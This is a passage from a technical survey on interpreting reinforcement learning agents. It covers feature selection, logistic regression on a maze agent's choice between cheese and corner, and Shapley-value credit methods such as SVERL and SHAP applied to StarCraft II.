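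An existing agent that plays from pixels may rely on something other than the features DRS selects for a new agent. For example, it might play Pong using the position of the opponent's paddle, and a researcher could check this by removing that paddle from the game.

When a network has to predict the features from images, some overlap between them is useful. Suppose a feature differs between two states and the network predicts it correctly 85% of the time. The two predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. With two such features and independent errors, the chance that at least one still separates the states is about 93%. A variant called DRS-log accounts for this benefit of overlap. In CartPole, where features based on speed were only about 85% accurate, both versions did at least 58% better than the alternatives.

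The accuracy and number of features both limit performance. In CartPole, agents with two features scored at most 38 out of 100, and agents whose features were 85% accurate scored at most 43. Agents with three features at 95% accuracy reached 77.

A person can also correct a wrong feature value while an agent of this kind is running. To simulate this, Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained most of the agents and then replaced a random half of the feature values with the true ones. The agents with DRS features scored highest afterwards (last column of the table), but they had also scored highest before the corrections. The experiment therefore does not establish that well-chosen features make corrections more effective, and it did not test what happens when the person makes mistakes.

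DRS was also compared with human choices on a set of bird photographs, a task with no sequence of actions. Earlier researchers had picked 112 of the set's 312 features by hand, and DRS picked the same 112. The much simpler variance method did too, so the result is weak evidence for DRS in particular.

### The cost of labels

DRS needs the value of every candidate feature before it can discard any, and outside a simulator someone has to supply those values as labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed to train an agent that acts on readable features. In the paper's tests, an earlier method that labels every state used between 1 million and 15 million labels, while LICORICE used 300 in Door Key, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. LICORICE's agents earned at least 99% of the maximum reward in all five test environments.

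It saves labels in three ways:

- It alternates between learning the features and learning the policy, because a better agent reaches states that a beginner never sees. Without this, reward in CartPole fell to 53% of the maximum.
- It keeps only a random sample of the states the agent visits, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. Without this, reward in Door Key fell to 78%.
- It trains several models to predict the features and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. Without this, reward in a game with moving obstacles fell to 58%, though the results varied widely between runs.

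The labels in these tests came from the games' code or memory rather than from people, who would make mistakes. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. Agents using its labels earned 83% of the maximum in Door Key and 88% in the obstacle game, but less than 25% in the other three. These figures, too, predate current models.

The Pong results show that an agent can play well even when many of its feature values are wrong. With 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward, but 65% of its feature values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, 24% were still wrong. The test was strict, since each feature has at least 88 possible values and a near miss counts as an error.

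### Features found by clustering

Another way to avoid labels is to let an algorithm find the groups. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does this with agents that play Go on a 7-by-7 board, mainly to transfer strategies between them. Part of each agent's network turns a board position into 128 numbers. Pravetz used K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to sort positions into 64 clusters based on these numbers, then trained a new policy whose only input is the current position's cluster. For the strongest agent, the new policy won 99.1% of its games against the Go program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original.

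Pravetz then ran two tests on policies of this kind. In the override test, he replaced the cluster number with a different one 2,500 times, and the policy changed its move in 69.4% of cases. The clusters cause the new policy's decisions because the cluster number is its only input. Pravetz presents the result as evidence that the clusters cause the agent's decisions, but the test does not show that the original agent used the same groups.

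How often a feature occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the ablation test, the policy played random legal moves whenever the board fell into a particular cluster. The most common cluster, cluster 47, covered 33% of positions, and random play there reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Cluster 16 covered only 15.4% of positions, but random play there reduced the win rate to 51.8%.

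However, win rates in this setting are a weak measure of strategy. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position it encountered into a single cluster, so its policy could not respond to the board, but it still won 98% of its games.

Clusters also have no names, so someone would have to look through the positions in cluster 16 and decide what they have in common, and that answer might not hold if the clustering were run again. Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starts and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.21, but a second measure showed more overlap, and he concludes that the broad structure is stable although the cluster numbers change between runs.

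In the Atari game Breakout, the original agent earned 15.1 points per life, while the policy based on clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the low score to K-means, which grouped frames that look alike but need opposite moves because the ball is travelling in different directions. A hand-written feature for the ball's horizontal velocity would separate those frames, and its meaning would be clear from the start.

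## Predicting an agent's choices by regression on features

The simplest use for a short list of features is to predict what an agent will do. When the agent has two options, such as going through a door or walking past it, the standard tool is logistic regression. It gives each feature a weight, which shows which choice the feature is associated with and how strongly.

### From features to a probability

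The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $\beta_j$, called its coefficient, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

The total z is called the log odds. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. Many researchers also penalise the size of the coefficients using L1 regularisation, which sets the weakest ones to exactly zero.

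Researchers measure accuracy by how often the model's more probable answer is right. They test the model on episodes held out from fitting, because a model with many features can fit coincidences. They also need a baseline for comparison. If an agent goes through the door 90% of the time, always predicting "yes" is 90% accurate, so a model with 91% accuracy adds very little.

A feature can also affect the agent's choices without improving the model's accuracy. Suppose a feature raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9. The model predicts "yes" in both cases, so its accuracy is the same with or without the feature, even though the agent says "no" four times as often in the first case as in the second.

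### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

A 2023 study shows what this method can do and how it can mislead. It used an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to play a game in which a mouse walks through a random maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares, and the mouse learned to reach it in nearly every episode. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The agent sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory.

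Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in the online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or to the corner. In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so there is nothing to predict. In the others, the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at what they called the *decision square*.

Videos of the mouse suggested that three distances matter: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. The researchers measured each as a straight line and as a number of steps through the maze. They also tried two definitions of the corner, the single top-right square and the 5-by-5 block. They fitted a regression model on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. With four features, it predicted the mouse's choice correctly 83.3% of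 the time, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to corner square | −2.786 |
| Straight line from decision square to corner block | +1.326 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −1.084 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.623 |

A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when the distance is longer. The positive coefficient surprised the researchers. The mouse had always found its cheese near the corner, so they expected it to be less likely to pursue cheese far from there. When they used this feature alone, its coefficient was negative, as expected.

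One reader suggested that a more distant corner is less worth walking to, so the mouse goes for the cheese. Another reader warned that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

### The follow-up

In response to that warning, Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 usable ones. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which became the new baseline. The 11 candidate features were the two kinds of distance for each of five pairs of places, plus a measure of the cheese's position on the grid.

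Six features beat the baseline when used alone, all with negative coefficients. The other five scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. The researchers then fitted one model with all six and another with three.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Coefficient, six features | Coefficient, three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to corner block | 77.5% | +0.282 | |
| Straight line from cheese to corner square | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
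| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Steps from cheese to corner block | 73.5% | −0.003 | |
| Steps from cheese to corner square | 73.2% | +1.142 | |
| Accuracy of the whole model | | 84.1% | 82.4% |

Grietzer and Turner kept the three features whose coefficients stayed clearly negative in the larger model. The feature whose coefficient was surprisingly positive in the first study did not beat the baseline on its own, and they concluded that it was a statistical artefact.

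### How correlated features mislead

A cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. In these mazes the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. The regression can separate their effects only by using mazes where one distance is large and the other is small, such as those where the cheese is just behind a long wall.

The *variance inflation factor* (VIF) measures how serious this problem is:

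$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in feature j that the other features can predict. Grietzer and Turner treat a VIF above 4 as a warning sign. In the three-feature model, the VIF is 1.05 for the distance from cheese to corner, 4.64 for the steps to the cheese and 4.66 for the straight-line distance to the cheese. A VIF of 4.64 means that the other two features predict 78% of the variation in the steps to the cheese, which makes the coefficient's margin of error about 2.2 times as wide as it would be if the steps were uncorrelated with those features.

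Collinearity is much worse in the six-feature model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the academic paper from the same project, reports VIFs of about 108 for the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner. These features measure almost the same thing, so their separate coefficients of +0.282 and −2.522 mean little.

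Correlation can also reverse a sign. The arithmetic is easiest in ordinary linear regression with two features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlations with the outcome are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their correlation with each other is ρ, the second coefficient is

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $r_1 = -0.5$, $r_2 = -0.4$ and $\rho = 0.886$, then $\beta_2 = +0.2$. The second feature has a negative correlation with the outcome, but its coefficient is positive.

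A reversed sign can still be meaningful. These mazes have no loops, so the only route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square. The length of that route is therefore the sum of the steps from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. Once the regression accounts for the steps to the cheese, only the steps to the corner can vary. The coefficient of +1.142 thus suggests that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision square, as the reader had proposed.

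Grietzer and Turner advise against interpreting this feature, partly because its sign flips and partly because they see no intuitive mechanism for it. But saving effort is a fairly intuitive mechanism, and adding the feature to the three-feature model raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%. Their rule of discarding features whose signs flip may have removed a real influence.

Removing features one at a time can also be misleading. The three-feature model's accuracy falls only from 82.4% to 81.9% without the step distance to the cheese, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance. Each feature seems almost unnecessary because the other can replace it, but removing both lowers accuracy to about 77.3%.

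### Do the results hold up?

Grietzer and Turner refitted the six-feature model on 2,000 random splits of the data, and the coefficients of the three chosen features never changed sign. Every split reuses the same 5,239 mazes, so this is weaker evidence than the number of splits suggests. They also fitted models on 200 random subsets of the features. The coefficients for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese kept their signs, but the one for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times. Mini and colleagues report no sign changes for any of the three.

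A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test. Most of the results held, but removing the straight-line distance to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. In the first batch, removing it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to 13 agents trained with different cheese areas, including the original agent, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the steps to the cheese and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative for all 13. The coefficient for the straight line to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one. The original agent's coefficient for the straight line was about twice as large as its coefficient for the steps in this smaller sample (−0.745 against −0.348), but the two were nearly equal in the full sample. The researchers warn against relying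 on the size of these coefficients.

Another problem is that the regression predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese, which is not quite the same as whether it chooses to go there. The agent samples each move from its action probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to stray. If it has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step, it completes a 10-step route 90% of the time but a 30-step route only 74%. The number of steps to the cheese would then predict success even if it had no effect on the agent's choice.

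To get around this, Grietzer and Turner edited some mazes by hand and looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Lengthening the route while keeping the straight-line distances the same reliably made that move less likely. Edits that changed the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make and gave mixed results.

Grietzer and Turner call their analysis "extensive but non-rigorous", and say a statistician told them that no rigorous method would be easy to apply. They are confident that the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner affect the agent's decision, but have only weak evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese does. That assessment seems right, but the main text of the later paper goes further and concludes that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The second batch of runs gives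 little support for this conclusion.

An easy way to check the regression would be to simulate choices from known coefficients and see whether it recovers them. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) reports this check for a study of human choices. The researchers simulated 100 players for each set of coefficients, with 160 choices per player, and the recovered coefficients correlated with the true ones at 0.81 to 0.97. Running the same check on the real mazes, where the distances are correlated, would show how well 5,239 choices can separate the effect of step distance from that of straight-line distance.

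### What the coefficients mean as probabilities

Grietzer and Turner do not give units for their coefficients, but the features cannot be raw numbers of squares. If they were, a cheese 10 squares from the corner would lower the log odds by 14, and the mouse would almost never get it.

The numbers do fit standardised features, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the distances have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the three-feature model then implies that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71% of mazes, which matches the observed 71.4%. On that reading, the coefficients convert to probabilities as follows:

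| Maze | Log odds | Probability of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| All three distances average | 1.355 | 0.80 |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.050 | 0.49 |
| Steps to the cheese one standard deviation higher | 0.778 | 0.69 |
| Straight line to the cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.839 | 0.70 |
| Both distances to the cheese one standard deviation higher | 0.262 | 0.57 |

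The last row is more realistic than the two above it, because the two distances to the cheese usually rise together.

These probabilities are approximate. In the model, each extra unit of distance changes the log odds by the same amount, but the team's plot of success against the cheese's position showed a clearly nonlinear relationship. Success was close to perfect inside the 5-by-5 block where the cheese had been during training.

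### Competing heuristics or one utility function?

Turner and colleagues wanted to know what kind of decision-maker the agent is. They favour *shard theory*, the idea that training produces a collection of separate drives, or "shards", that each become stronger in situations like those where they led to reward. The mouse might have one drive towards cheese and another towards the corner. The main alternative is that the agent maximises a single utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome.

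A simple version of the utility view would give the cheese and the corner fixed values and discount them by the time needed to reach them. The mouse would choose the cheese whenever

$$\gamma^{d_{\text{cheese}}}\, V_{\text{cheese}} > \gamma^{d_{\text{corner}}}\, V_{\text{corner}}$$

where the two exponents are the numbers of steps to each place. Straight-line distances do not appear in this formula. If they affect the choice when the numbers of steps are held constant, the mouse is not following this rule.

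The regression is evidence against this simple rule, mainly because of the distance from the cheese to the corner, the strongest of the three features. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

However, Grietzer and Turner describe a slightly richer utility function that might explain this. Suppose the agent gains value at every step from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount from reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Cheese would be worth more near the corner and less if it takes many steps to reach. They doubt this model would predict the agent's behaviour well, but say it deserves a fair test.

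This function explains both of the well-supported effects. The case against it is that it does not explain an effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese, but that distance made no difference in the second batch. Even if the effect is real, the agent's goal might depend only on the number of steps, which the agent might estimate poorly from a picture. The straight-line distance would be a good guess, since its correlation with the number of steps is 0.886.

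A good fit also cannot show that the agent has no utility function, because the three-feature model can itself be read as one. In economics, random utility theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, where utility is a fixed part plus random noise (*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, 2026). With a standard choice of noise, this gives exactly the formula for logistic regression. The disagreement is therefore about which description is simpler and predicts better. Grietzer and Turner argue that a utility function that mixed all these distances would look contrived.

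They also suspect that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function. The regression can't test this because it uses only one decision from each maze. A test would need to compare the agent's choices at many squares of the same maze.

A reader of the follow-up objected that the agent may be too weak to support general conclusions. He predicted that DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would get the cheese more often even with the same training mazes. He gave it a 50% chance of succeeding more than 90% of the time and a 20% chance of succeeding more than 99% of the time. With success rates that high, the regression would have little to explain. He also thought that placing the cheese in more varied locations during training would produce an agent that nearly always finds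 it.

Turner replied that the network already gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and that a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer does too. Even an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block sometimes went to the top right instead. But he agreed that placing the cheese in 25 random squares across the maze might produce an agent closer to a pure cheese-finder. They did not settle the matter with an experiment.

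Turner also argued that this kind of network is poorly suited to searching for a route. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* gives some reason to think a different design would behave differently. Its network applies the same layers repeatedly and appears to solve mazes with a known algorithm, blocking off dead ends until only the route remains. But the network learned from correct answers rather than from reward, so the study is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

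### Newer studies

More recently, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents with memory in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They trained agents to survive in a 96-by-96 world while seeing only a 9-by-11 window. The agents must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food in any one place runs out for a time. The researchers used a regression to predict which known food patch an agent would return to from what had happened at each patch earlier in the episode.

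The agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Being near water made no difference. Since the patches are often out of view, these results suggest that the agents use their memory of past events.

However, the researchers identified each choice by looking back 50 steps from the moment the agent ate, so the data exclude trips the agent abandoned. An agent that walked the same loop repeatedly might also tend to return to patches where it had eaten less often. The regression is good evidence that a patch's history predicts the agent's choice, but weaker evidence for the "planning-like" behaviour that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

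Researchers can avoid the correlation problem by setting the feature themselves. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents watched moving dots and reported their overall direction. The researchers varied the share of dots that moved together, and a logistic curve fitted each agent's accuracy with an R² of 0.996. Agents with a higher discount factor were slower and more accurate, and their curves were steeper.

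Researchers now use similar regressions to study language models that choose products or tools for a user. When there are more than two options, they use a *conditional logit* model, which gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}$$

With two options, this is logistic regression on the differences between their features. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fitted the model to the shopping choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rating 0.1 higher multiplied the odds of choosing one product over another by 1.6 to 2.3, depending on the agent, while a price 10% higher lowered them by 14% to 19%. The researchers also gave products badges such as "sponsored" at random, so the differences in choices between badges are causal effects.

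Language models also respond to the order of the options, which could distort the other coefficients. *PriceBench* (2026) presents every pair of options in both orders, so that the intercept captures any preference for the first one. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) varies only one property of the tools at a time and includes a separate term for each position in the list.

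That design still fails when a model's choices are too consistent. If the model always picks the option with the better value, a larger coefficient always fits better, so the best estimate is not finite. The researchers mark such cases instead of reporting a number. The same problem would arise with a game-playing agent whose choice depended entirely on one feature.

A weighted sum can also misrepresent how an agent decides. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), price had a moderate effect on language models' choices when one product had a better rating, but nearly decided the choice when the ratings were equal. The researchers suggest that the models compare ratings first and use price mainly to break ties. A regression with a single coefficient for price would average the two effects and describe neither situation well. The usual remedy is an interaction term, which lets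 the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. The maze regressions had no such terms, although shard theory predicts that the cheese's influence on the agent depends on the situation.

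## Dividing credit among features with Shapley values

The maze regressions gave each feature one weight for all mazes. To explain a single decision, a researcher needs to know how much each feature contributed to the agent's action in that state. Many researchers measure this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Researchers treat the features as the players and a quantity such as the probability of an action as the payoff.

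### A case with two features

Suppose an agent opens a door with probability 0.85 when it knows two features, A and B. With neither feature it would open the door with probability 0.25, with only A 0.55, and with only B 0.35. Together, the features raise the probability by 0.60. To divide that rise, reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
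|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A alone adds 0.30, and B alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the agent knows both, and the Shapley values split it equally between A and B.

For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

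Here F is the full set of features, C is a subset that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the payoff when the agent knows only the features in C. The function v is called the *characteristic function*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before feature i. With two features, it is always one half.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

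- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Nullity: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies those three but still gives a share to a feature that contributes nothing.

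The axioms don't determine v(C). An agent normally sees all of its features, so someone has to decide how it would act if it saw only some of them. Different choices give different Shapley values, and most disagreements about the method are about this choice.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It fills in missing features from the agent's own experience. To find how the agent would act in state s if it knew only the features in C, SVERL takes all the states the agent visits that match s on those features and averages its action probabilities over them:

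$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when the known features have the values $s_C$. The resulting policy has the smallest mean squared error from the original of all policies that use only the known features.

SVERL then defines a separate characteristic function for each of the things a person might want explained:

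| What to explain | Payoff when the agent or observer knows only the features in C |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The averaged probability of the action, as above |
| Outcomes | The return the agent really gets if it acts on the averaged probabilities whenever it is in state s, and normally everywhere else |
| Predictions | The value estimate, averaged over the same matching states |

One of the paper's examples is a small grid. Square 1 is at the bottom left, square 2 is to its right, and squares 3 and 4 and the goal lie in a column above square 2. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability, loses 1 point per move and earns 10 at the goal. Its policy is to go east from square 1 and north from every other square, so its return from square 1 is 6. The features are the agent's x- and y-coordinates.

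Suppose the agent is in square 1 and knows neither coordinate. It then acts as it does on average, going north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. A wall blocks the way north, so the agent needs seven attempts on average to leave, and its return drops to 0. If it knows x, it can tell that it is in square 1, and its return goes back up to 6. If it knows only y, it could be in square 1 or square 2. Because it visits square 2 twice as often as square 1, it goes east a third of the time, for a return of 4.

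Beechey and colleagues calculate the credit for the return. The same definitions give the other two columns:

| Known features | Probability of going east | Actual return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Credit for x | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| Credit for y | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

The x-coordinate gets +4 for the outcome because knowing it lets the agent choose correctly. It gets −1.19 for the prediction because square 1 is the farthest from the goal, so learning that the agent is there lowers the estimate. Someone who mistook the prediction value for the outcome value would think that knowing x harms the agent.

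Knowing a feature can also lower the agent's return. In square 2, knowing only y reduces the return from 6.83 to 6.5, because the agent is then more likely to act as if it were in square 1. As a result, y gets a credit of about −0.17 there.

### Why earlier uses did not explain outcomes

Most earlier work used SHAP, a 2017 software package that approximates Shapley values for any model that turns inputs into numbers. Saulières describes two versions used in reinforcement learning. Kernel SHAP works with any model, while DeepSHAP works only with neural networks.

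Several research groups applied SHAP to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show that this explains only a prediction of the agent's return, not the return itself. When a perfect agent plays a perfect opponent, every game is a draw and the expected return is 0 from every position. No square helps to predict the result, so SHAP gives every square zero credit. But when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block, SVERL's outcome values give the most credit to those two marks, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose.

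Other groups applied SHAP to the policy to explain the agent's behaviour. This can give misleading results when the model outputs the number of the chosen action, because SHAP averages the model's outputs. If left is 0, stay is 1 and right is 2, the average of left and right is "stay", which the agent might never do. Averaging the probability of each action avoids this problem.

To explain an agent's outcomes, a researcher must limit which features the agent observes, let it act on those alone, and measure the return it gets. Running SHAP on an existing network does not involve these steps.

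### Approximating the values

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset requires an average over the states. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a 4-by-4 version of Minesweeper, which has 16 features (65,536 subsets) and about 175,000 states, and they describe this as the feasible limit. Raman and colleagues have 228 candidate features for Pong, which is far beyond that limit.

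Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. Their method, FastSVERL, has two main steps for explaining behaviour:

1. One network receives states with randomly chosen features blanked out and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look identical once features are missing, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the characteristic function.
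2. Another network takes a complete state and an action and outputs the credit for every feature at once. It learns by making the credits of the features in each subset add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅). With the right weighting of subsets, and with the total fixed by the efficiency axiom, the best fit is the Shapley values.

To explain outcomes, the method also has to learn what return the agent would get for each combination of state and known features.

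Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error was below 0.01 for the action probabilities, the returns and the credits for the returns. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be half of B's credit in the door example. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the credits.

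Larger versions of Mastermind had 24, 30 and 36 features, and the largest had at least 280 billion states. For explanations of behaviour, the network in step 1 took 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates to settle and the network in step 2 took 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. This does not establish that accuracy stays the same, because nobody can compute the true values for these games. A low training error in step 2 means that the credits match the predictions from step 1, which could be wrong. In a set of grid worlds, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed error did grow with the number of states, though hardly at all with the number of features.

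A variant drops the network in step 1. For each update, it picks one random state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. Each update is noisier, but the noise averages out. In the 53-state game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. The saving may be harder to achieve in a large game, where few recorded states match on many features.

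The networks can also train alongside an agent that is still learning. The error rose sharply as the agent improved when the explanations were updated only once or twice per agent update, but it stayed fairly low with ten updates.

### Explaining an agent in StarCraft II

In an early study, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) applied SHAP to a much longer list of engineered features. They trained an agent on a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent's units start at the bottom of a map and must destroy an enemy command centre at the top. The agent can gain tanks or Banshees by capturing buildings on the way. Banshees are aircraft that can fly over obstacles, and the command centre's defenders have no weapons against aircraft. In 1,000 test episodes, which lasted 160 steps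 on average, the agent destroyed the command centre in 36%, lost all its units in 25%, and ran out of time in the rest.

The researchers did not explain the agent's orders directly. They explained *interestingness* measures, numbers calculated at every step from the agent's networks to point people towards moments worth examining. There were five basic measures:

| Measure | Calculation | A high value means |
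|---|---|---|
| Value | The value estimate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | The agent predicts a high return |
| Confidence | 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its maximum | The probability is concentrated on few actions |
| Riskiness | 2 × (highest action probability − second highest) − 1 | One action stands out |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value estimate is changing, rescaled | The predicted return is rising |
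| Incongruity | Reward + γ × new value estimate − previous value estimate, rescaled | The step went better than the agent had predicted |

The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so confidence and riskiness each had four further versions, making 13 measures.

The names "confidence" and "riskiness" can mislead. An agent that chooses one of two actions with probability 0.9 has a confidence of only 0.06 on this scale, and an agent can be highly confident and wrong. For agents that learn action values, riskiness is meant to compare the best action with the worst. This agent had no action values, so the researchers used its probabilities instead, and a high riskiness score does not show how bad a mistake would be.

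For each measure, Sequeira and colleagues trained a surrogate model with XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The input was 529 features, covering the types, health and number of units, as well as distances, movements and the orders the agent had given. They then used SHAP to divide each surrogate's prediction among the features.

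The researchers left two measures, goal conduciveness and incongruity, out of the analysis because the surrogates could not predict them well. Both depend on how the value estimate changes over several steps, but the surrogates' input described only one step at a time. The surrogates for the other measures mostly predicted well, but the test was easy because the researchers held out random steps rather than whole episodes. A step in the test set therefore usually had near-identical neighbours in the training set.

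The features that most influenced the predicted value were the distance to the command centre and to the enemy in general, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. During an attack, the predicted value was higher when the agent's units were closer or healthier, or when the enemy was weaker. A player would expect roughly this, so the result is a useful check that the value estimate is sensible, but it reveals little new.

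The researchers plotted the credit for each step separately rather than only an average. This is useful because, as Beechey and colleagues prove, a feature's credit for behaviour or predictions under SVERL always averages to zero over the states the agent visits, as positive and negative credits cancel out.

Sequeira and colleagues also looked for steps where a measure was unusually high or low. In one episode, the agent's confidence in its orders to the Banshees fell suddenly around step 85. The replay showed the Banshees breaking off their attack on the command centre while the agent's units began to target enemy ground troops. The features with the most SHAP credit described the same events. The researchers concluded that confidence fell because the Banshees, which usually attack the command centre alone, had to help the ground units. They suggested keeping ground units out of fights once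 the agent has aircraft.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Some of the features describe the agent's own orders, which it chooses using the same probabilities that determine its confidence. "The Banshees stopped attacking the command centre" may therefore be another description of the change in behaviour rather than its cause. The researchers did not rerun the episode with the ground units somewhere safe to see whether confidence stayed high.

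*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) added two measures. Stochasticity is based on how spread out the agent's predicted returns are, and familiarity is based on how closely the predictions of several learned models of the environment match. The paper also tried the measures on Breakout and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The Hopper agent's confidence in controlling its foot rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect. The SHAP analysis still covered only StarCraft. Neither paper tested the explanations on people, although an earlier version of the measures had been tested in a user study.

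### Explaining the surrogate instead of the agent

The StarCraft study applied SHAP to the surrogate, not to the agent's network. The credits therefore add up to the surrogate's prediction, even when it is wrong. If the surrogate predicts a confidence of 0.3 and the true value is −0.2, SHAP divides 0.3 among the features. Even a surrogate that predicts perfectly may rely on different features from the agent. For example, the agent takes a map of the battlefield as input, and the surrogate might use a distance that the agent's network never computes.

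Applying Shapley values to the policy itself avoids this problem. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) do this as one step towards building a readable surrogate.

### How correlated features share or swap credit

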